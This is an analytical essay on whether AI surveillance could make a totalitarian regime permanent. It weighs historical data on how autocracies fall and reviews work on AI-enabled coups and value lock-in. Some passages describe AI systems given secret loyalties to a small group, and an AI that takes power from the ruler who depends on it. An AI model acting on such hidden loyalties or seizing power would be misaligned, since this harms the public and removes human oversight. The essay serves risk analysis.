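Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) uses the term "robust totalitarianism" for something close to Ord's enforced dystopia. Dafoe thought lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, sensors and digital footprints could together make it possible. He listed it among the extreme risks from AI, alongside war between great powers and AI systems with the wrong goals. Like Amodei, he did not think surveillance would be enough by itself.

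### What moves a use along the range

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, classified harms by scope and severity in a grid that Grey and Segerie reproduce. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational, meaning that a harm affects almost all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing harm kills people or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

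Scope is hard to measure because it depends on whom one counts. In the police camera example, the system scanned 100,000 people and flagged 28, 10 of them by mistake. Supporters can say that it troubled 10 innocent people, and opponents can say that it searched 100,000. An assessor should start from the 10 to estimate wrongful arrests, but from the 100,000 to estimate a chilling effect, because anyone scanned may have hesitated to join a demonstration.

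A mild harm can also have a very wide scope. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes systems that would catch every shoplifter, litterer and jaywalker, officially record each offence and alert the authorities at once. The essay warns that such systems will chill social progress. One possible reason is that laws often change only after people have broken them and others have seen that no harm follows. England punished sex between men until 1967. If software had caught every couple in the 1950s, fewer of their friends and relatives would have had the chance to change their minds. People can endure a fine for each small offence, but if a society could no longer test its own rules, later generations would suffer the loss too.

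Severity depends partly on what one values. For Ord, the worst thing about a permanent dystopia is the good future it prevents. People who care most about preventing suffering look at what the rulers would do to their subjects. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, worries that malevolent and fanatical people with access to very powerful AI might bend the world to their beliefs instead of giving them up. He thinks this matters much more to those who want to avoid vast suffering than to those who want to secure a good future. A dull, paternalistic permanent regime and one run by sadists could destroy similar amounts of potential, but the second would cause far more suffering.

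Bostrom's grid has no separate axis for whether people can undo a harm. The scope axis partly covers this by counting generations, and the definition of "crushing" partly covers it by requiring permanence. For surveillance, it is better to assess reversibility separately, because some parts of the harm are easier to undo than others. A city can switch off its cameras in an afternoon. Deleting the records takes longer, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. An opposition party whose organisers have gone to prison or into exile may need many years to recover, and someone held in a camp for three years cannot get that time back.

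Surveillance also differs from most other harms because it can help to prevent its own removal. A government can use a system that reads messages and tracks journeys to identify the people organising a campaign against that system. An assessor should therefore find out who would have to act together to end the system, such as voters, judges, journalists or members of parliament, and whether it gives the government power over them. If it does, the system belongs closer to existential harm than the harm to its present victims would suggest.

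### One seizure of power or many failures

Amodei and Hendrycks mostly describe rulers who deliberately use surveillance to find their opponents and other tools to defeat them. In their account, the danger depends on who controls the system and whether others can refuse their orders. Amodei's main fear about the tools of force is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

Amodei answers two objections to this account. The first is that a country could deter a conqueror with nuclear weapons. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. The second is that defences will improve along with the tools of attack. He thinks a country could build such defences only with comparably powerful AI, and worries that whoever leads may pull further ahead by using each generation of AI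 to design the next.

Even if several countries keep up with one another, Amodei expects each could repress its own people, because the population would have no powerful AI of its own. This step in his argument is weaker, because it assumes governments will keep the best systems to themselves. The OpenAI researcher wants the press, ordinary citizens and oversight bodies to have strong AI so that they can watch the government. That would help where people can use AI freely, but much less where the police can arrest them for what they find.

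Other authors think that a catastrophe could happen without a ruler planning it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms weaken the institutions that would normally contain them, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. Her scenario for 2040 combines surveillance, loss of trust, manipulation, security threats, economic disruption and violations of rights.

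Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where a critic could object. The claims are that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. Surveillance is one of the harms, along with cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

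Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Bales suggests that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others, and describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can shield themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what has gone wrong.

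For example, suppose a government can deal with ten units of trouble a year, and that cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation each cause six. The government can cope with any one of them alone, but if all three occur in the same year, eight of the 18 units go unaddressed. An assessor who examined each harm separately would conclude that the government could cope.

The model needs an explanation of why a crisis that weakens governments would end in a regime strong enough to control everyone. Bales acknowledges this tension and suggests that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or that a weak state might fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more face recognition after unrest, which is evidence for a more ordinary link between crisis and surveillance. If other governments react the same way, a crisis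 that causes unrest will also lead to more surveillance, whether or not anyone intended to build a dictatorship.

Bales then describes three routes from interacting harms to existential catastrophe. Surveillance matters most on the route he calls extreme power concentration, in which unequal access to AI makes a few people, companies or countries much more powerful. Surveillance and automated armies help them keep that power, while disinformation makes it harder for other institutions to stop them. On one of the other two routes, people hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that they can no longer correct the results. On the other, AI systems seize power from a society that is too divided to resist.

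*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) focuses on the loss of human influence. Governments listen to their people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI replaces much of this labour, people lose that leverage, even if elections continue and nobody intends to disempower them. Xu's finding that Chinese counties spent less on welfare once they could identify activists suggests that surveillance could have a similar effect.

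Hendrycks and colleagues class the concentration of power as malicious use, which puts the focus on stopping dangerous people, while Grey and Segerie list it among the accumulative systemic risks, which have no single culprit. An assessor worried about a coup can learn a lot from one system's chain of command. To assess accumulation, they have to look at all of a country's systems together, along with the health of its courts and press, because a government can build something dangerous out of purchases that each seemed acceptable.

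The accounts also overlap. Amodei considers it possible that somebody could take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when anyone would know it was happening. That would be a deliberate seizure of power, but it would look like an accumulation to the people living through it. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the OpenAI researcher guesses that a disaster would come from a combination of factors, and compares this with the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

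None of this establishes how likely an accumulative catastrophe is. Bales sets out only to show that the danger is plausible enough to explore, and deliberately leaves out ways in which AI could strengthen defences or government. Harms can also interact helpfully, and he gives the example of dramatic accidents that lead to careful regulation. Surveillance scandals can also lead to reform. After Snowden's revelations, the United States Congress ended the bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015. The polycrisis argument is therefore strongest for countries where the press can no longer expose a scandal or exposure no longer leads to reform.

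### Which danger should come first

Many researchers who study discrimination and surveillance object to the whole discussion of existential risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored present ones, including data theft, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial published that June, made a similar case.

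They object for three reasons. Politicians have limited time, so a hearing about superintelligence may replace one about face recognition. Companies may prefer to discuss whether a future product could end the world because that is less awkward than answering for what they sell now. And stories about future victims can obscure that present victims are often poor, Black or members of a persecuted minority.

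Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, respondents who saw warnings about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public, but little evidence about legislators, funders or newspapers. Their attention and money are easier to use up, so the objection still stands for them.

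Those who give priority to existential risk also have a numerical argument. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a worldwide totalitarian regime will arise this century. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the expected number of victims is 8.2 million, fewer than the roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims already under surveillance in Xinjiang. If the regime lasted for ten more generations of the same size, the expected number would rise to about 90 million. On these figures, the future danger outweighs the present one only if the total includes later generations.

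The probability in this example is invented, and nobody has a reliable one. Critics can reasonably refuse to let a guess decide how much help people in a camp receive, but they cannot treat the probability as zero just because nobody can measure it. The choice is also less stark for surveillance than for some other risks, because limiting what the police may collect protects people now and makes a future tyranny harder to build. A campaigner against face recognition and a researcher worried about Ord's enforced dystopia could support the same law for different reasons.

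AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, worry mainly that people will lose control of AI altogether. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an introductory answer that describes the situation in early 2024, accepts that surveillance and autonomous weapons might allow a stable global totalitarian state. It adds that preventing misuse would not be enough, because well-intentioned people could still accidentally cause an existential catastrophe if their AI pursued the wrong goals. A would-be dictator would face the same problem, because using an AI system to control other people requires being able to control the system.

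The same page quotes Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, who considers the risks of AI-enabled totalitarianism "at least 10% as important" as those he works on. That figure is a minimum, and even a tenth could justify much more work on totalitarianism. Suppose that losing control of AI is ten times as important, and that 100 people work on it for each person who works on totalitarianism. Totalitarianism would then have ten times as much importance per worker, so the next recruit should work on it if they would be equally useful in either field.

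People who worry more about tyranny also reply that successful alignment could make the problem worse, because an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a secret police force as well as safer for a hospital. In the tax example, every AI agent behaves well by its own standards, and the result is still political persecution. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the OpenAI researcher rejects relying on an AI system's good character to stop a power grab, arguing that AI systems usually lack the context to recognise one. The researcher also does not want them to decide for themselves when to leak secrets.

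The order of priorities matters most when measures against one danger increase another. If a government restricts the best AI to a few trusted companies and agencies, terrorists will have more trouble getting it, but those agencies will gain an advantage over everyone else. For this reason, the researcher is wary of broad restrictions and prefers narrow ones aimed at measurable risks.

People who rank surveillance as a grave danger can still disagree about how to deal with it. Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory tests for powerful AI models before release. These would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not surveillance. He would address surveillance by changing the law, for example by stopping the US government from buying bulk data that people have given to private companies. The OpenAI researcher wants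 AI companies to measure and report the risk of mass surveillance much as they do for bioweapons. Such tests could support legal limits but would be a poor substitute for them, because they can show whether a model can identify anonymous writers but not whom a government will ask it to identify.

### Three systems compared

The first of three examples is a camera system in a city of 9 million, with a watchlist of 10,000 wanted people. The second tracks one ethnic group, as the platform in Xinjiang has done. The third is hypothetical and tracks everyone in the world for a single government.

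| | City watchlist | Tracking an ethnic group | Worldwide system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it may track or scan | 9 million | 13 million | 8.2 billion |
| Share of humanity | 0.1% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Serious harms | Wrongful arrest, fear of protesting | Internment, separated families | Punishment of dissent everywhere |
| Who could end it | A minister, a court or the voters | The national government, perhaps under foreign pressure | Its rulers, or people resisting under its watch |
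| Place on Bostrom's grid | Local, mostly endurable | Local, crushing for many victims | Global and perhaps crushing; pan-generational if permanent |

The city system and the ethnic surveillance system in Xinjiang cover similar numbers of people, but they differ in what happens after an alert and who can stop it. In the city, an officer needs a reason to arrest someone, and a court can release that person. In Xinjiang, officials sent people to camps because they could not clear them of suspicion.

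Few authors would call the city system catastrophic, but they would disagree about how closely to watch it. Weidinger and colleagues would focus on what it reveals about individuals. Sania and colleagues would examine whether its safeguards work. Bales would see it as a small contribution to a larger danger, with an effect that depended on what else was going wrong in the country. Amodei's red line against domestic mass surveillance is hard to apply here because his examples involve recording conversations and working out people's loyalties, and he does not say whether scanning a crowd for 10,000 suspects would also cross the line.

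The second system exposes a weakness in the usual definitions. It monitors 0.2% of humanity, far below the threshold that Grey and Segerie use for a catastrophe. Yet the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. If the government also succeeded in ending their religion and language, the loss could be permanent for the group, though most of humanity would hardly notice. Critics of existential risk research could fairly say that a scale that classes this as a local harm is a poor guide to what deserves attention now. A defender could answer that Bostrom's scale measures what humanity as a whole could lose, and that it need not be the only measure of urgency.

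Authors also differ on what the Xinjiang system implies for the future. Amodei sees China as having the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism, so he would treat the system as an early stage of it. Ord's definition gives less reason to do so unless the system spreads beyond one region.

Ord and Bales would both count the third system as existential if it were permanent. Amodei would not require a single world government, since he also fears a world divided among several autocracies that each repress their own people. An alignment researcher might agree that such a world would be terrible but think that people are more likely to lose control of AI before any government could build it. Gebru and the other critics would object that the example is speculative and that the first two systems already have victims.

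A use's place on the range can change when the facts behind it change. The first two systems could run on the same cameras and software. A government could turn one into the other with a new list of faces and new orders for the officers who receive the alerts, without buying equipment or telling the public.

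## Testing the claim that surveillance could make a regime permanent

A worldwide tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe only if it lasts, and no totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Soviet Communists ruled Russia for 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Anyone who thinks AI surveillance could make such a regime permanent has to explain what brought down earlier ones and why the same causes would not bring down this one.

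The argument has three premises:

1. Autocracies end through coups, revolts, splits in the elite, failed successions, foreign pressure or economic failure.
2. AI could close each of these routes.
3. A regime with every route closed would last indefinitely.

If all three are true, AI could make a regime permanent. People often reduce the argument to the part about revolt. For example, *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?* argues that AI would "make dissent virtually impossible" and so lead to a stable totalitarian state. The second claim follows from the first only if dissent is what usually brings autocracies down.

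### How dictators lose power

Most dictators lose power to people who work for them. For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left by a constitutional process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
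|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts all 205 removals by insiders as coups, whether army officers or party colleagues carried them out, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. He concludes that a dictator has to control the population and share power with the allies who help control it. Watching the public helps mainly with the first task, and the public accounts for 62 of the 303 exits, or about a fifth.

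That fifth may be too low for today. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends the data to 2012, the share of autocrats ousted by revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, while coups became rarer. In Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this partly to the decline of military regimes, which change leaders mostly by coup. Such regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when the article was written. Coups are still a serious danger to rulers, though. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a University of Essex dissertation, counts 245 successful coups between 1950 and 2024, or about three a year.

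A dictatorship often outlives its dictator. When assassins killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and little else changed. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, therefore define a regime by the rules that decide which group can supply leaders and who influences policy. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

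The median regime in their data lasted 14 years, but the median unbroken spell of autocracy lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. People can thus live under autocracy for generations even though no single regime lasts that long. Turnover still matters because new rulers may relax the old controls.

The risk also varies by type of regime. In any given year about 2% of monarchies fell, compared with about 13% of military regimes. Force ended more than 80% of the regimes built around one man and more than 60% of those run by a dominant party. Military regimes more often ended through an election or a rule change made by insiders. Surveillance cannot prevent that kind of ending, because the people who control it are the ones who choose to leave.

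The first premise is roughly right, but its six routes overlap. Economic failure removes a leader only if officers, crowds or successors act in response. In Romania, nearly a decade of shortages preceded the riots of December 1989. A crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, but as the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest. Svolik classifies the case as a popular uprising, though it also involved economic failure and a split in the elite. If surveillance had kept the crowd from forming, the army might never have had to decide whether to keep using force, so stopping revolts could also prevent some of the betrayals that follow them.

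The list also leaves out rulers' mistakes. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), a study of every democratisation since 1800, finds that deliberate decisions by rulers to share or give up power can explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers who were trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened them, such as starting a reform they could not control. To last, a regime would have to keep avoiding such mistakes.

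### The arithmetic of lasting a thousand years

Suppose a regime has the same chance *h* of ending in every year. The chance that it lasts *n* years is then (1 − *h*)^*n*, and half of all such regimes are gone after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*) years.

If each regime has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, half of them will be gone after about 13.5 years, close to the median that Geddes and colleagues found. If surveillance stopped every uprising and removed all public pressure but did nothing else, it would cut the yearly chance by a fifth, to 4%. Half of the regimes would then be gone after about 17 years instead of 13.5.

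Even this assumes perfect surveillance. Beraja and colleagues found that a larger stock of police face recognition reduced surges of unrest in China by about a quarter. If the technology also prevented a quarter of successful revolts and public campaigns, the figure would rise only from 13.5 to 14.3 years.

Another three and a half years would matter a great deal to the roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, who would spend about 45 million more person-years under surveillance. But an extension of that length is far from permanent. The next table applies Svolik's shares to the same 5% and closes the routes one after another.

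| Routes closed completely | Yearly chance of ending | Half are gone after | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.5 years | practically zero |
| Uprisings and public pressure | 4% | 17 years | practically zero |
| Coups only | 1.6% | 43 years | 1 in 12 million |
| Uprisings, public pressure and coups | 0.6% | 116 years | 1 in 390 |
| All but foreign intervention | 0.26% | 262 years | 7% |

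These figures are illustrative, because Svolik's shares describe how leaders fell, rather than how regimes did, and omit leaders who died in office. They also rest on the assumption that preventing one way of removing a leader would not affect the others, although opponents who cannot protest may turn to a sympathetic general. The table still shows that preventing coups would protect a ruler much more than preventing revolts, and that preventing both would not be enough to make a regime permanent.

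For a regime to have a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, its yearly chance of ending must be about 0.07%, roughly 1/72 of the original 5%. If the six routes in the first premise contributed equally, each could succeed only about once in 8,700 years.

The historical record is too short to confirm that a regime has reached that level of safety. Geddes and colleagues' data cover 4,587 country-years. When something has never happened in *N* independent trials, statisticians usually put the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*N*, which here is 0.065% a year. A way of falling that has never occurred since 1946 could therefore be common enough to end about half of all "closed" regimes within a thousand years. This is a problem for the third premise, because nobody can list every way of falling that has to be closed off.

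However, a defender of the argument can reject the assumption that the risk is constant. Suppose the chance of ending starts at 5% a year and falls by a tenth each year because the regime keeps getting better at protecting itself. After about 40 years it has dropped to 0.07%. The yearly risks add up to a finite total, which leaves the regime with about a 60% chance of never ending. If the risk instead stops falling at 1%, half of the regimes that reach that point end within another 69 years. Permanence thus depends on whether something keeps lowering the risk after the first improvement. The past average is also a poor guide to one exceptional regime, and a single one would be enough if it ruled the world.

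### Hidden sceptics and the problem of succession

Long before software could read and summarise a message, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that better surveillance would help to root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer" ("The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008). After Stalin's death, the Soviet state kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so catching more of them would have gained it little.

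Caplan thinks the real weakness was succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions starved. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and allowed some criticism of Stalin. After Mao's, Deng Xiaoping in practice returned farming to private hands. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, whose moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes. On this account, both regimes could have kept their totalitarian policies, but new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them.

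Outside rivals made succession more dangerous for totalitarian regimes, because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas and falls behind its neighbours. A world totalitarian government would not face this dilemma. It could stagnate without risk, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. A few totalitarian blocs, as in Orwell's *1984*, might also be stable as long as none of them liberalised.

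The technologies that worried Caplan would help a ruler choose or shape successors, or do without them. Brain scans might reveal sceptics in the party. Drugs or genetic selection could make people docile, and life extension could keep a dictator in office for centuries.

AI can make surveillance better at revealing what people think. Language models can infer traits that writers never state, as the tests on Reddit comments showed, and a ruling party could apply them to everything a candidate had written in 20 years. This could help the party exclude people whose writing had revealed their doubts. It would work less well on officials who had learned to write only what the party wanted to read. Missing information may not have been the Soviet leaders' main problem anyway, since Caplan says they could have considered only hardliners but did not make holding power their top priority. A candidate's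 file also cannot show that he will change his mind ten years after taking office.

If each leader rules for 25 years, a regime needs 40 successions to last a millennium. To have a 50% chance of getting through all of them without a reformer taking power, its screening of successors can fail only about once in 58 successions. The Soviet Union brought two reformers to power within 32 years of Stalin's death.

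Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next 1,000 years, and then last for 1,000 or more, at 5%. He called this guesswork, but his conditional estimates show what he thinks matters:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, left to parents | 3% |
| No condition | 5% |
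| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

In his estimates, going from many countries to one multiplies the risk by 250, while the choice between free and regulated genetic screening changes it by a factor of about three. He gives no separate figure for surveillance.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. It gives a dictator who has the technical means and tries to entrench his rule a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan's estimate of 5% over ten centuries comes to about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly, so the two estimates look similar. But the risk may not be spread evenly, since Caplan expected world government to emerge only gradually. The agreement is also weak evidence because neither estimate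 rests on data and 80,000 Hours had read Caplan.

### Forces that do not depend on loyalty

Surveillance should be useful against coups, because plotters have to meet or send messages, and phone and location records can reveal both. In Svolik's theory, a dictator is stopped from taking power from his allies only by their threat to replace him. If they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed, he can take power gradually until they can no longer threaten him. Reading his ministers' messages helps a dictator do this, because it makes them less sure that a rebellion would succeed.

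However, building such a system can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. Allies who notice that the ruler is tapping their phones have a reason to strike before the system is complete. Rulers whose allies can no longer threaten them also still lose power in other ways. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign occupier; Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising; and Stalin, who died of a stroke.

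A regime also needs people to act on what its surveillance finds. Ceaușescu knew where the crowd was, but his soldiers would not keep attacking it. To prevent both coups and revolts, a regime therefore needs forces that will obey any order.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how AI could supply them. Today even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. The researchers consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They identify three ways in which such systems could help a small group seize power:

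- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others use and trust.
- A few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, which it says could happen even in an established democracy.

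How much surveillance helps a group depends on how the group takes power. In Wiblin's (2025) interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three possibilities. An elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances would benefit most from surveillance, because it could show which judges, legislators or journalists were vulnerable to pressure. In a military coup, it could help the plotters find people organising resistance, but they would still need armed forces that followed their orders. A private group that built its own AI-controlled army would have little use for mass surveillance beforehand, and a government that monitored factories and data centres might discover the group in time.

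Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to think that AI could weaken people's ability to check power by refusing to cooperate. But seizing power takes much less time than keeping it for a thousand years, and others could use the same methods against whoever had seized it. A dictator who replaces his generals with AI depends on the people who train, update and maintain it, and one of them could secretly make it loyal to somebody else. Insiders were responsible for two thirds of the exits in Svolik's data, and the people who run the AI might take the generals' place as insiders.

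### Goals that outlive the ruler

If an AI system could govern after a dictator's death, the regime would not need a reliable successor. According to 80,000 Hours, the most extensive discussion of this possibility is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people can. The report argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions of years or longer. It does not claim that this is likely.

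The argument for permanence starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. An institution could store its goals, and the AI systems that pursue them, in many places and regularly compare the copies. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being damaged between yearly checks. With five copies, the chance that a majority are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. With 15, it is less than one in a trillion. Human dynasties and political parties have no comparable way to keep their beliefs constant.

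Goals also need interpretation when the world changes. An institution could run a fresh copy of the original AI system and ask how its goals apply to the new situation, as a court might consult the people who wrote a constitution if they were still alive. If a system's behaviour drifted, the institution could restore an earlier version. Finally, the institution would need enough economic and military power that no outsider could destroy it.

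The calculation about copies is sound only if the copies fail independently. A faulty update or a hacker could damage all 15 at once. Even if the files stay intact, the AI may not behave as its designers intended, because the files could preserve a mistaken goal. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that people will have solved this problem, known as alignment.

In such a regime, surveillance would serve a different purpose than it does in Xinjiang, and isolated dissenters would hardly matter. 80,000 Hours describes a dominant state that monitors the technological progress of anyone who might challenge it, inside or outside its borders, and crushes those who begin to build power. The state would have to find a few people in a laboratory anywhere in the world, and missing one such group might be enough to end its rule. If ten serious challengers appeared every century and the regime had a 99%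 chance of catching each one, its chance of catching all 100 in a thousand years would be about 37%.

### How such a regime could still end

Other countries are the most familiar obstacle to a permanent regime. They directly removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's data, but Caplan thinks they matter more than that because they offer a visibly better life and punish stagnation. The usual reply is that a country with a commanding lead in AI could subdue the others. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could allow this, and Caplan answered that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly on the technology for long enough. He is probably right about ideas, which leak easily, but a lead based on large stocks of computer chips and the power stations to run them could last longer. The lead would still have to last until every capable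 rival had given in.

Surveillance only partly fixes a regime's poor information, because frightened people hide what they think from their rulers. Poor information can lead to disaster, as when Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Economic decay often follows too, but it is less likely to end a regime than it seems. Communist rule was secure during the worst famines, and North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s.

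Statistics on economic crises can also mislead. An influential study by Adam Przeworski and co-authors concluded that such crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that its data show only that crises do not make democracy more likely. A crisis can bring down one dictatorship and leave another in its place.

AI might also make a ruler less dependent on workers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Strikes and emigration would matter much less to a government that controlled such an economy. But the government would still need to repair its machines and adapt to surprises, and decay would still endanger it as long as any competitor existed.

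The people who run the surveillance may be the greatest threat to the ruler. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the army's security service, led the investigation, used it to arrest the army chief of staff, and then took power himself. Rulers have traditionally guarded against such threats by having several agencies watch one another. This protects the ruler but also makes the agencies hide information. AI could reduce the number of people with access, but some would remain as long as the system needed human engineers to maintain it, and each of them would have more power than any Stasi officer had.

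Hacking could give the same power to an outsider. Chinese surveillance systems have already leaked more than once, including in the China Cables and through the police platform that Hofer found. These leaks embarrassed the government without threatening its rule, but a break-in would be much more serious if armed machines took orders from a central system. A regime could reduce this risk by keeping its systems separate and using its best AI for defence. If hackers still had a 1% chance of taking control each year, half of such regimes would lose control within 69 years.

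An AI system might also disobey. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that someone who uses AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. Such a person has to trust the system with force and cannot easily use people to control it, because it has replaced them. This is a strong objection to the idea that a dictator could rule securely through AI, but it offers his subjects little hope, since they would still have no say if the AI took over. An AI that refused to persecute people could help them, but only if it did not also try to rule them.

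### What exists now and what the argument assumes

Much of the argument's appeal comes from combining systems that police already use with others that nobody has built.

| Route | What present systems can do | What permanence would require |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Identify organisers and trace protesters afterwards | Forces that never refuse an order |
| Coup or split elite | Track officials' phones, movements and contacts | A system that answers only to the ruler and that no insider can turn against him |
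| Succession | Search a candidate's records and writing for doubts | Reliable knowledge of private beliefs, or an AI that keeps the regime's goals after the ruler dies |
| Foreign pressure | Monitor foreigners, exiles and calls abroad | Lasting dominance over all rivals, or a world without free countries |
| Economic failure | Log purchases, journeys and electricity use | An economy that runs without willing workers |

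Governments already have some tools for watching their own staff, such as the Xinjiang app, which monitored the junior officials who used it. It is much harder to watch a defence minister who knows the system and may have friends among the people who run it.

The second premise is therefore well supported only for part of one route. Present systems can make revolts harder to organise, and they can probably expose careless plotters. No government has police or an army that could function without people, though progress in AI could change that quickly. No AI system has existed long enough to show that it would keep its goals over decades. Only time can provide that evidence, although researchers might find ways to predict how a system will behave before anyone has to rely on it.

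The most informative change to look for in a particular system would be the removal of people who could refuse an order. A city that doubles its cameras can find demonstrators more easily, but police officers still have to arrest them and judges still have to sentence them. A smaller purchase that let one office command armed drones without an officer's consent would do more to prevent both coups and revolts, even if it didn't help identify anyone new.

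## Weighing surveillance as a protection against catastrophe

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance among the technologies that could help a regime entrench itself, but adds that it could also help to stop bioterrorists or a group planning a coup. If one person could one day kill millions with cheap equipment, the police might have to watch everybody to prevent such an attack.

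### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and he attributes this to luck rather than care.

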